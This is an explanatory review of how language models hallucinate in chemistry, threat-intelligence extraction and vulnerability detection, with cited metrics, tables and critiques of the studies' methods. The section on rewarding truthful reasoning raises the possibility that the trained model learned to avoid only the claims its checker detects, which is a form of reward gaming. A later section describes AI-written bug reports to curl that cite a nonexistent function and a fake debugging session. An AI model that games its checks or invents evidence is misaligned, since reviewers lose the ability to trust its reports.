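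The third level is whether the statement is true of the molecule in question. Suppose a chemist asks for ethanol and the model writes `COC`. The string is valid, but it represents dimethyl ether, a real molecule with the same formula as ethanol, so only a comparison with ethanol's structure reveals the error. A model could therefore have a validity rate of 100% without ever writing the right molecule.

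That comparison needs care because one molecule can have several SMILES strings. Open Babel's *Representing Molecules* gives the example of `OCC`, which is ethanol written from the other end. A program has to convert both strings to a standard form, canonical SMILES, before comparing them, or it can mark a correct answer wrong.

### Why shared words are a poor guide

Many models describe molecules in prose, and researchers often score the descriptions with BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference is "This organic compound belongs to the class of benzamides" and the answer is identical except that it ends in "carboxylic acid".

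Eight of the answer's ten words match, and the three scores range from 82.6% to 85.7%. But the question asked only about the functional group, and the answer names the wrong one. A model that has learned a database's stock phrases but little chemistry can still get high scores.

### How Mol-Hallu works

Li, Lv and colleagues propose a score called Mol-Hallu, which gives more weight to chemical terms that the answer gets wrong. It identifies the terms using a list of 97,219 entries, which a language model compiled from two chemical databases and people then reviewed. About half of the entries describe structure, and the rest cover properties, uses and natural sources.

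A term earns full credit if it appears in the reference answer. Otherwise it earns partial credit *w*, based on a longer description of the molecule:

*w* = (*number of its entities found in the description*)/(*number of its entities*).

This partial credit matters because a short reference seldom lists everything true of a molecule. Hippuric acid, for instance, is both a benzamide and a carboxylic acid, so either answer could be right.

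The program calculates the precision of the chemical terms, *P<sub>e</sub>*, and of the other words, *P<sub>o</sub>*. It does this for single words and for phrases of two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean. It combines the two precisions according to how many terms are wrong:

*γ* = 1 − √(*N*<sub>wrong</sub>/*N*<sub>total</sub>)

*P* = *γP<sub>o</sub>* + (1 − *γ*)*P<sub>e</sub>*

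*Mol-Hallu* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

*R* is recall, the extent to which the answer contains the reference's words and phrases. If one of an answer's four terms is wrong, *γ* = 1 − √0.25 = 0.5. With *P<sub>o</sub>* at 0.90, *P<sub>e</sub>* at 0.60 and *R* at 0.80, *P* is 0.75 and the score is 0.77. If every term is wrong, *γ* is 0 and the ordinary words no longer count towards precision, so the score falls close to zero. The "carboxylic acid" answer scored 1.6%.

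A higher score means less hallucination, even though the paper calls a model's average score its "hallucination rate". A score of 60 doesn't mean that 40% of the answer is false. If all the terms are right, *γ* is 1 and precision depends entirely on the other words, so a correct answer in unusual wording loses points. Omissions also lower the score by reducing recall. The formula gives full credit for the term in "ethanol has no hydroxyl group", because it checks whether the term belongs to the molecule and ignores the "no".

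Some published examples suggest that the score is too lenient. In one, the reference answer is that a compound may react with nucleophiles and bases because it has ketone and lactone groups. The scored answer replaces all four terms, attributing reactivity "towards aromaticity and methoxy" to "solubility and reactivity groups". This nonsense scored 66.1%, higher than any model's average in the study.

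### What Mol-Hallu found

Li, Lv and colleagues scored 20 models on questions about molecules from the PubChem database. The table shows six of them. The researchers gave the two DeepSeek models ten worked examples but did not train them for the task.

| Model | Type | BLEU-2 | Mol-Hallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolT5-small | Specialised | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| MolT5-base | Specialised | 50.2 | 44.7 |
| MolT5-large | Specialised | 49.6 | 60.1 |
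| 3D-MoLM | Specialised | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General-purpose | 49.3 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose, reasoning | 32.1 | 46.7 |

Better task scores did not always mean less hallucination. MolT5-base scored slightly higher than the smaller and larger MolT5 models on all five word-overlap measures, but about 15 points lower on Mol-Hallu. 3D-MoLM shared far fewer words with the references than MolT5-base did, but scored higher on Mol-Hallu. The paper does not explain why the middle-sized MolT5 model did so much worse, and the result is odd enough that the test should be repeated.

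The paper also concludes that training models to reason increases hallucination, based partly on DeepSeek-R1 scoring lower than DeepSeek-V3. This is less convincing because DeepSeek-R1's BLEU score was also 17 points lower, so some of the gap may come from its wording.

Many of the questions gave both the drug's name and its SMILES string. In a separate experiment, Li, Lv and colleagues hid the name or replaced it with a misleading one, and accuracy fell by 21%. Removing the SMILES string lowered it by only 5%. The models had mostly learned to associate facts with names, which doesn't help with a new molecule that has no name yet. The researchers then retrained two models with the names hidden and taught them to prefer true answers to versions with swapped terms. This raised the models' Mol-Hallu scores by only two to three points.

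### Checking the reasoning against the structure

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) checked the traces of three models specialised for chemistry (Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether-0) and one general-purpose model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received 16,107 prompts. The tasks included drawing a molecule from a description, describing a molecule, and retrosynthesis (working backwards from a product to its starting materials).

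The researchers extracted claims with fixed rules instead of a language model. Their program uses a library of chemical names and synonyms to find mentions of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule. RDKit then searches the relevant structures for the matching pattern of atoms. For example, it would find the hydroxyl pattern in `CCO` but not in `COC`. A chemist among the researchers checked 257 extracted claims without seeing the verdicts or knowing which model had written each claim, and judged 249 (96.9%) to be correctly extracted. Nobody measured how many claims the program missed.

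A claim about a functional group counts as fabricated only if the group is missing from the question, from the model's own answer and, if there is one, from the reference molecule. This rule is lenient. If the model should draw ethanol but writes about an ether group and answers `COC`, its answer does contain an ether group, so the study counts an error in the answer and not a fabrication in the reasoning.

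Even the most accurate of the four models fabricated about 14% of its claims, and Chem-R fabricated 22.6%. When Chem-R drew molecules from descriptions, 35% of its traces contained at least one fabricated claim. In one case, it drew the right molecule after writing about nitrogen atoms that the molecule does not contain.

A correct answer was little guarantee of sound reasoning. On the same task, Chem-R got 41% of the molecules exactly right, but about 31% of those answers came with a fabricated claim. The rounded figures imply that the rate for its wrong answers was not much higher, at about 37%.

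*Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) uses GPT-5 as the judge and reports the share of molecules for which a model names at least one functional group that isn't there. Its figures are therefore not comparable with Chem-R's rate, which is per claim.

### Do the answers depend on the reasoning?

Li, Ren and colleagues took answers that Chem-R had got right, altered the trace or the question, and had the model answer again.

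| Change | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Synonyms for functional groups in the trace | 2.3% |
| Wrong functional groups in the trace | 7% |
| Another molecule's trace in place of the whole trace | About 30% |
| Wrong functional groups in the question | 41% |

The last row covers 669 answers, and the others about 4,950. Wrong functional groups in the trace spoiled only 5.1% of those same 669 answers. The model evidently relied far more on the question than on its own statements about functional groups. It still had the original question when the researchers altered the trace, which may have helped it ignore the false claims. But in a related test, altering a claim the model had inferred had as little effect as altering one it had copied from the question.

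The reasoning trace still affects the answers, since replacing all of it made nearly a third of them wrong. This seems to be partly because Chem-R often drafts pieces of the molecule in SMILES before answering. Among correct answers with such a draft, replacing the draft with a valid but wrong structure made 11.4% wrong, compared with 5.7% for wrong functional groups. ChemDFM-R rarely writes such drafts, so this finding may not apply to other models.

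A chemist who reads that a molecule "contains a carboxylic acid" may take this as a reason for the model's answer, but the model may not have used it. The researchers did not test whether such claims mislead chemists.

### Rewarding truthful reasoning

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not penalise false claims made on the way to an answer. Chem-R was built from Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model that fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on chemistry examples lowered the rate to 22.1%, and further training that rewarded only correct answers left it almost unchanged at 22.6%.

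Li, Ren and colleagues continued training Chem-R with a different reward:

*reward* = 0.1*F* + 0.4*A* × *C* + 0.4(1 − *H*/100) + 0.2*G*.

*F* rewards correct formatting and *A* rewards a correct answer. *C* is 1 if the trace contains no fabrication and 0 otherwise, so a single false claim cancels the credit for a correct answer. *H* is an overall hallucination score from 0 to 100, and *G* rewards naming functional groups that are present. The new model, Chem-R-Faithful, fabricated 4.3% of its claims and did no worse on the tasks.

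That is a large improvement, but the same program supplied the reward and measured the result, so the model may have learned to avoid the kinds of claim the program can detect. It also wrote its complete answer inside the trace in 22% of cases instead of 14%. A claim counts as supported if it matches the model's own answer, so settling on an answer early makes later claims easier to get right, even if the reasoning has not improved. The researchers trained the model only once and call it a proof of concept. A fairer test would have chemists mark a sample of the model's traces, including claims outside the program's vocabulary.

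### What still needs a chemist or an experiment

Software can settle statements about structure, but many statements that chemists care about go beyond it.

| Statement | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| `CO(C)C` is a possible uncharged molecule | Software that counts bonds |
| `OCC` is ethanol | Software that compares canonical SMILES |
| `CCO` contains a hydroxyl group | Software that searches for a pattern of atoms |
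| These starting materials can make this product | A chemist's judgment, then an experiment |
| The reaction has a yield of 80% | An experiment or a reliable record of one |
| The compound is a sedative | Biological and clinical tests |

Explanations of how reactions work are also hard to check using molecular structures. *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (Liu, Bie and colleagues, 2026) evaluated its chemistry model, OmniChem, by having Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, judge answers to 471 questions. The resulting hallucination rate depends on how accurately Gemini assesses chemistry.

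Yu and colleagues show that automatically checking whether a reaction's atoms balance can miss faulty proposals and reject sound ones. One proposed reaction combined a starting material with HATU, a reagent that helps other molecules join together. The element counts balanced because HATU contains plenty of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, but an essential ingredient was missing, since the product included a 2-picolylamine group that neither ingredient could supply. A sound proposal may not balance because chemists often leave out water and by-products.

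A reaction can also have all the right ingredients and make the wrong product. *SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a target molecule with an ether group next to a carboxylic acid. The obvious plan is to form the ether by joining 5-bromosalicylic acid to 2-chlorobenzyl bromide, but under the conditions this reaction needs, the acid group reacts first and forms an ester. The ester and the intended ether have the same formula, like `CCO` and `COC`, so counting atoms cannot distinguish them. Of the models whose results the paper shows for this case, all the specialised ones and two of the three general-purpose ones proposed the faulty plan.

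Zhou and colleagues at XtalPi, which sells chemistry software, present a rule-based checker that looks for such conflicts. When the checker reordered each model's ten best suggestions, the rate of faulty first choices fell to between 0% and 6.9%. These figures count only the faults that the checker can detect, so they exclude any others a chemist might find.

In *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis*, Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025) instead had chemists grade each reaction as a "safe bet", "worthwhile", "rather not" or "nonsense", and counted only "nonsense" reactions as hallucinations. Each route received the grade of its worst step. Their own system, from the company Molecule.one, proposed no nonsensical routes for 32 new drug-like targets. With so few targets, the true rate of nonsensical routes could still be around 10%.

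Language models are not yet a good substitute for chemists in judging whether a reaction is feasible. Yu and colleagues had two chemists label 751 reactions as feasible or not, then tested whether models agreed. The best was Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, with a balanced accuracy of 68%. This is the average of the share of feasible reactions it accepted and the share of infeasible ones it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each rejected only about half of the infeasible reactions proposed by retrosynthesis software.

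The chemists independently agreed on only 77.9% of the reactions, with a kappa of 0.55. Experiments don't always resolve such disagreements. The benchmark includes 93 reactions that had produced nothing in the laboratory, and the chemists judged 79 of them feasible because a reaction that fails under one set of conditions may work under another.

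## Errors in threat intelligence

The answers that analysts want from a threat report are usually in the report itself, whereas chemists may need an experiment to find out whether a reaction works. Analysts want to know which group attacked, when its campaign began, which vulnerabilities it used, and which ATT&CK techniques describe its methods. They also collect indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as network addresses, domain names and the hashes that identify malicious files. Defenders search their networks for these indicators, so a false one can lead them to investigate a harmless machine.

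To test how well a model extracts details from threat reports, researchers have people record the correct items for each report and compare the model's list with theirs. Suppose the attackers in one report used two vulnerabilities, and a model lists five CVE identifiers, including the two correct ones. Its precision is 2/5, or 0.40, and its recall is 2/2, or 1. A model that lists only one of the two has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50. Defenders using the first list would waste time on three irrelevant flaws, and those using the second would leave a real one open. If a question has a single answer, such as the name of the group, a wrong name counts as both a false item and a missed one, so precision and recall are equal.

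### Full-length reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) lists earlier studies that tested models on very short texts. Their inputs averaged 18 to 106 words, and precision, where reported, was 0.83 to 0.89. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma instead used 350 complete reports on campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569.

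In the test, three general-purpose models had to name the group, the campaign (the group plus its starting date), the vulnerabilities and the attack vector, which is the attackers' way in, such as an infected email attachment. The models chose the attack vector from a fixed list. The table gives precision and then recall for prompts without worked examples.

| Item | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
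|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Campaign | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.83 |

About three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of the correct ones. Mezzi and colleagues report an overall precision of 0.76, which matches the average of Gemini's four figures, while GPT-4o's average is 0.70.

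The earlier studies also used different models, texts and tasks, so the gap between their results and 0.76 does not show how much of the problem comes from length. In one direct comparison by Mezzi and colleagues, a model extracted everything correctly from a paragraph but returned extra groups and dates when given the whole report. Repeating this comparison for all 350 reports would measure the effect of length.

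### Worked examples and fine-tuning

Mezzi and colleagues conclude that neither worked examples nor fine-tuning helps much, but their figures are more mixed. Adding examples to the prompt raised precision on vulnerabilities by six or seven points for every model and lowered the scores for naming the threat group by three to seven. Chance could explain changes of this size, because they set aside only about 105 reports for testing, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly seven points around a score of 0.82.

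Fine-tuning had larger effects, improving some scores and lowering others. Gemini's precision on attack vectors rose from 0.68 to 0.89, but its recall on vulnerabilities fell from 0.90 to 0.63. GPT-4o's score for naming the group fell from 0.87 to 0.68. The main results for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and Mistral models are identical to two decimal places on every item. This is very unlikely for two different models, so one set may be a copying error.

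The researchers also asked the models about each group without supplying a report, as an analyst might ask a chatbot. Without worked examples, the models recalled only 6% to 17% of the vulnerabilities that the groups had exploited. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o recalled none. Its Brier score on that question was 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible score, so it gave wrong answers with almost complete confidence.

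### Repeated runs and confidence

An analyst who runs the same report through a model twice may get two different lists. Mezzi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times with the settings that should make the output most repeatable, then calculated an interval for the average score. The intervals were at most 0.03 wide when the models had a report to work from, and wider when they answered from memory. With worked examples in the prompt, the interval for Gemini's recall on vulnerabilities ran from 0.19 to 0.25.

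A model's average score can stay steady while its answers change, so these narrow intervals don't rule out the inconsistency the paper describes. If a model finds one of two vulnerabilities on Monday and the other on Tuesday, its recall is 0.50 both times, but the defenders patch different software. Reporting how often all ten runs gave the same list would have been more useful.

The researchers could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because token probabilities were not available for the other two models. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and then the Brier score.

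| Item | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |

A model that always reported 50% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.25, and GPT-4o's confidence in its vulnerabilities scored worse than that until fine-tuning improved it. The Brier score for attack vectors is oddly high for an ECE of 0.13, which allows at most about 0.35 if each group of answers covers a narrow range of confidence. The researchers may have marked or grouped the answers differently for the two measures.

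### Newer models list too much

All three of those models are now old. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) reports results on the same collection for newer general-purpose models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. The models found 86% to 90% of the correct vulnerabilities, but their precision was only 0.06 to 0.07. GLM listed an average of 15 CVE identifiers per report, although the answer key had at most two for each.

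Qian scored models more strictly than the earlier study did, counting every identifier a model listed against a key that contained only the main ones for each campaign. These precision figures therefore do not mean that newer models are ten times worse. Naming conventions also affect precision. When Qian accepted different names for the same group, such as Winnti Group and APT41, DeepSeek's precision on groups rose from 0.39 to 0.57 in one comparison.

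To find out what the surplus items were, Qian sampled 360 from the two cheaper models and weighted the sample to represent their full output. About 66% were background mentions, which appear in the report but are unrelated to the attack. Another 20% were relevant but missing from the key, 10% were correct, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. Two other language models assigned these labels and a third settled disagreements, but no human expert has checked them.

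Qian's conclusion that hallucination is a minor part of the problem depends on what the analyst asked for. A CVE identifier that the report mentions only as background is a correct answer if the analyst asked for every identifier in the report, but a faithfulness error if the analyst asked for the vulnerabilities the attackers used, because the report does not support that answer. The same output could therefore have a hallucination rate per item of about 1% or more than 65%.

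Qian also inserted a false sentence into each of 45 reports. When the sentence blamed a different organisation for the attack, DeepSeek accepted it in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%. In these cases the models followed the source, as a faithful summary should. A better test of faithfulness was a sentence that named a fake vulnerability and said it was unrelated to the attack. DeepSeek still linked the two in 27% of cases, and GLM in 4.5%.

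Models can also omit relevant information. In *A SoK for SoCs*, the models found only 25% to 31% of the 1,472 indicators in 45 sandbox reports, with a precision of 0.51 to 0.78. Simple rules were less precise, at 0.09 for a permissive set and 0.41 for a restrictive one. The models judged values largely by their appearance. None of them detected masquerading (T1036), in which attackers disguise malicious files as ordinary ones, in the 21 reports that showed it.

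### Real numbers with the wrong meaning

Technique numbers are harder to extract than vulnerabilities because a report usually describes the behaviour without giving the number. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, compared models with 1,565 technique labels from the company's analysts.

| Model | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | General-purpose, reasoning | 0.35 | 0.18 |
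| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Specialised | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Specialised | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Even the most precise model was wrong about two thirds of the techniques it listed. Checking that each technique's number exists in the catalogue would catch few of these errors. T1556.004, for instance, is in the catalogue, but one model gave it the wrong name, "Bypass User Account Control". Checking the name as well would catch that error, but even a matching name and number would not show that the attackers had used the technique.

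*CortexCTI* (2026), a system that builds a database from threat reports, checks every number against the catalogue and so never outputs an invented one. Its prompt also includes warnings about two common mistakes: treating defensive advice, such as "enforce MFA", as something the attackers did, and overlooking a technique that the report describes by its result, such as encrypting a victim's files (T1486).

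Models can misread indicators in the same way. One model in Chen and colleagues' test reported a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of a program's source code, as the hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 letters and digits, so checking the format would not reveal the mistake. The system that Chen and colleagues built looks indicators up in outside databases such as VirusTotal, which collects scan results for suspicious files and addresses. They report that it raised precision on indicators by 26 percentage points, but their results table shows gains of only 1.9 to 5.3 points. The gain for GPT-4o was 2.6 points, so the 26 may be a 2.6 with a missing decimal point.

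### Invented network addresses

A model may invent an indicator of compromise when it cannot read the real one. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) planted a network address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs, then disguised the programs in 12 ways, from renaming variables to encrypting the address. They always left the decryption key in the code. Five general-purpose models, mostly from 2024, had to answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and give the address if they found one.

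All five models found the address in plain text, and four still found it when the researchers scrambled the program's structure. None found it when the researchers used encryption. Most missed it or answered that they did not know, but some produced a false address.

| Model | False values per query | Wrong share of "yes" answers | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 12.3% | 0 |
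| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23% | 0.6% | 37 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.11% | 0.3% | 94 |
| Grok-2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Command-R7B | 0% | 0% | 625 |

Morales and colleagues divide the number of false values by the total number of queries, about 4,360 per model, including those where the model reported nothing. An analyst sees only the reported addresses, and about one in eight of the addresses Gemini reported was wrong.

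One false address, 192.168.17.101, accounts for 206 of the 225 false values in the published list. It is in a range reserved for private networks, so it could belong to a printer or laptop in the defender's own office. The rest include a few other private addresses, several public ones, two web domains and phrases such as "Encrypted data". Morales and colleagues suggest that a model outputs a familiar private address when it cannot decode the real one. A filter that rejected private addresses would have removed at least 212 of the 225 false values but missed the public addresses, which are more likely to fool an analyst.

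Every program in the test contained an address, so the results do not show how often the models would invent one for a program that has none. A company scanning ordinary code would probably encounter more programs without an address than with one.

### Fabricated details of real vulnerabilities

A model can also give the right CVE identifier but invent details about the flaw. In *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, Han, Pan and colleagues (2025) had five general-purpose models combine each vulnerability's entries from four public databases into one description. Each description had five parts: flaw type, attack route, attacker type, root cause and impact. Evaluators compared the parts with official records for 100 CVE entries and counted a part as hallucinated if it contained any fabricated information.

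With an ordinary prompt, the models hallucinated between 9% and 25% of parts, depending on the model and the part. The researchers' method lowered the range to between 5% and 15%. It gives the model templates showing what each part should contain, and encourages it to keep details that appear in only one database. For GPT-4, the rate fell from 18% to 10% for root causes and from 9% to 5% for the kind of attacker. With only 100 entries, a single fall of this size could be chance, but the rate fell for all 25 combinations of model and part.

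These rates are per part, so an engineer who reads a whole description is more likely to encounter a fabrication. If errors in the five parts were independent, 50% of GPT-4's descriptions would contain at least one fabricated part with the ordinary prompt, and 31% would with the new method.

The official records are an imperfect standard. The four databases disagreed for 36% to 67% of vulnerabilities, depending on the part of the record, and for 23% none of them gave a root cause. A model that correctly supplied a missing cause could therefore be marked as hallucinating. The databases often differ only in detail. For CVE-2012-0045, a flaw in the virtual-machine software KVM, some mention that it affects only certain processors. GPT-4 left this out when given the ordinary prompt. It invented nothing, but an engineer reading its description could conclude that every machine was at risk.

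### Irrelevant detail and conflicting sources

Language models make errors on long threat reports partly because the reports cover more than one attack. Mezzi and colleagues point out that a report on one campaign may mention other groups that used the same method, or other methods that the same group used elsewhere. A report on the group APT37 seems to contradict itself, because one passage points to phishing links and another, read out of context, suggests that the attack vector is unknown.

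*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving GPT-5, a general-purpose model. A threat report cited PrintNightmare, a flaw in Windows printing that Microsoft had listed with many other vulnerabilities in a monthly security bulletin. GPT-5 wrongly inferred that the attackers had exploited all the others in the bulletin too. Retrieval can make this error worse, because a search that fetches the whole bulletin also brings in the unrelated flaws.

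Sources can also disagree about the same attack. After a group called Hafnium attacked Microsoft Exchange servers in 2021, some advisories described the patches as a complete fix, while others warned that the attackers' hidden access could survive patching. The conflicting reports led a system using Qwen, another general-purpose model, to overstate how well the patches worked. Early reports can also cause errors. In the attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit, a model attributed the attacks to a group called Silence because of a tool mentioned in early reports, although later evidence pointed to Cl0p.

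Meng and colleagues sorted failures by cause for both general-purpose and security-specialised models. A case could have several causes.

| Cause | General-purpose | Security-specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting reports | 25% | 19% |
| Outdated evidence conflicting with new | 18% | 10% |
| Items mentioned together but unrelated | 5% | 4% |

The last row is not directly comparable with Qian's 66% for background mentions. Qian counted every item the models extracted from reports, while Meng and colleagues classified whole cases from a wide range of tasks, including forecasting attacks and recommending patches. Language models, including some of those under test, did most of the sorting for Meng and colleagues, and people reviewed fewer than 2% of the cases at that stage.

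The remedies tested are fairly simple. The system groups passages by source and orders them by date, and the model must give evidence linking each item to the incident. With these and similar measures, failures caused by conflicting reports fell from 25% of cases to 4% for general-purpose models, and failures caused by unrelated items fell from 5% to 1%.

Software cannot easily check the evidence a model gives. A strict text comparison by Qian found matching evidence for only 24% to 40% of items, depending on the model, mainly because models give a technique's official name where the report uses ordinary words. A report may describe a "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment" without using the catalogue's term, "Spearphishing Link", so someone who knows the catalogue still has to decide whether the two match.

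## Reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist

Security teams also ask language models to search source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Most code has no vulnerability to find, but a model may invent one anyway. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, describes a report in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the debugging session was fake.

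Rule-based scanners raise false alarms too. A scanner might flag every line that copies data without first checking its length, even when an earlier function has already checked it. That warning is wrong, but the line exists and the rule is known, so an engineer can see why the scanner flagged it. A language model instead writes an argument with several steps, any of which may be invented, so the engineer has to check each one.

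Models can also mistake a safety measure for a flaw. Programmers use a method called dotenv to keep passwords in a separate file instead of writing them into the code. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that three small general-purpose models often reported this method as a password written into the code.

### Three kinds of failure

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a survey by Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), sorts the failures into invented vulnerabilities, patches that do not repair the flaw, and old findings presented as new.

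One source of evidence on invented vulnerabilities is *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight models, all now old, on 228 pieces of code. Renaming functions or variables led to wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions did so in 17%. Renaming does not change what a program does, so a model that changes its verdict after renaming is relying partly on the names.

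Some of the survey's other citations do not fit its claims. Ding and colleagues cite a study of hallucinations in code generation for the effect of renaming, though work by Ullah and colleagues still supports that claim. Ding and colleagues also say that security agents often misread the output of their own tools, but they cite a study of the code that GitHub's Copilot writes, which leaves the claim without evidence.

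The survey cites a 2023 study by Pearce and colleagues in which models' patches often treated only the symptom, for instance by adding a check for a missing value, and left the deeper flaw in place. Another of its sources, by Xia and Zhang, is less discouraging than the survey suggests. Its title reports that ChatGPT fixed 162 of 337 bugs, or 48%, at 42 cents each. A bad patch is a hallucination only if the model's output also states that the patch repairs the flaw.

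Developers fix some vulnerabilities without announcing them or requesting a CVE identifier. A model could find such a fix in a project's history and report the flaw as a new discovery, and a search of the public CVE catalogue would not reveal the mistake. The flaw was real, but the claim that it is new or still present is false.

Ding and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but delay can have the same effect. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public record of flaws that Anthropic had found with its Claude models. Developers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic reported them.

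### Prediction, deduction and missing code

Ding and colleagues attribute all three failures to the way a language model predicts what text is likely to come next, which leads it to supply a plausible step where evidence is missing. A human expert instead deduces that a flaw exists by following data through the program and checking that each step of an attack can happen.

They propose measuring this gap with a Deductive Coverage Score:

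*DCS* = *g*/*k*,

where *k* is the number of conditions that must hold for the flaw to be real, and *g* is the number for which the report gives specific evidence, such as a line of code. Take a report that an attacker could overwrite a program's memory. The attacker must be able to supply the input, the input must reach a dangerous operation unchecked, that operation must be able to run in realistic conditions, and the memory set aside must be too small. A report with evidence for three of these conditions scores 0.75.

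Ding and colleagues do not calculate the score for any model, so they argue for their explanation without measuring it. The score, as defined, rewards evidence whether or not it is true, so a fake debugging session could raise it. They also concede that human experts rely on pattern recognition and sometimes skip checks.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a test of four recent general-purpose models on 64 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Every flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The models flagged between 38% and 74% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. They named the right type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

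In one of their examples, the model reached a correct verdict through false reasoning. A function removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry's memory, and then wrongly reads the entry's name from that memory to write it in a log. The model reported a use-after-free but placed the flaw at an earlier line, so an engineer who trusted the explanation would repair the wrong line. An outdated comment there suggested that the program had already deleted the entry, when it had only removed the entry from an index.

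Hu and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind correct verdicts as often as behind incorrect ones, which fits the prediction account. Their headline figure, that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, is harder to accept, because their table supports it for at most one of the four models, Claude Sonnet 5. That model made unverifiable claims in 34% of its responses. It cited outside knowledge in 44%, and 61% of those citations were wrong, which adds about 27% of responses. The two faults therefore affected at most 61% of its responses, and fewer if some responses had both. For each of the other three models, the same sum is no more than 28%.

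Missing code could explain many of the same errors. The models were given only extracts from each project, and 19% to 34% of responses contained unverifiable claims, such as guesses about functions outside the extract, which a human expert would also have to guess about. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026), a study of mobile network software, identifies missing context as a major source of hallucinated flaws. For example, a model may report an attack that the program already prevents by checking the message elsewhere.

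Supplying more code does not necessarily solve this. *ChainVul* (2026) gives the example of the function `nntp()`, whose flaw is clear only to someone who sees that a request for memory can fail. The relevant code spans two functions, but `nntp()` has 67 direct callers and callees, so including them all would make the useful one hard to find.

Models that report a vulnerability in patched code do not always miss the patch. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) examined patched functions on which two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, disagreed. The model that raised the false alarm ignored the patch in 8 cases, but in 29 it identified the patch and judged it insufficient. That judgment may be wrong, but making it requires more than matching the code to a familiar pattern.

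Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a model the same functions with and without the relevant surrounding code. If most false reports disappeared when the surrounding code was included, missing code would be the main cause. Until someone does this on a large scale, the prediction account is plausible but unproven.

### A comparison on 150 functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised model with six general-purpose ones in May 2026. In the white-box part, where models could read the source code, each model judged 150 functions in C, Java and Python, of which 78 were vulnerable and 72 were sound. To get credit for a vulnerable function, the model also had to name the right category of flaw.

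The specialised model, Defense-LLM, was made for the paper by training an open model with 80 billion parameters on examples of attacks and defences. It is designed to call a function sound when in doubt.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found | Recall | Sound functions flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-LLM (specialised) | 66 | 85% | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 82% | 11 | 15.3% |
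| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 90% | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 74% | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 91% | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 92% | 31 | 43.1% |
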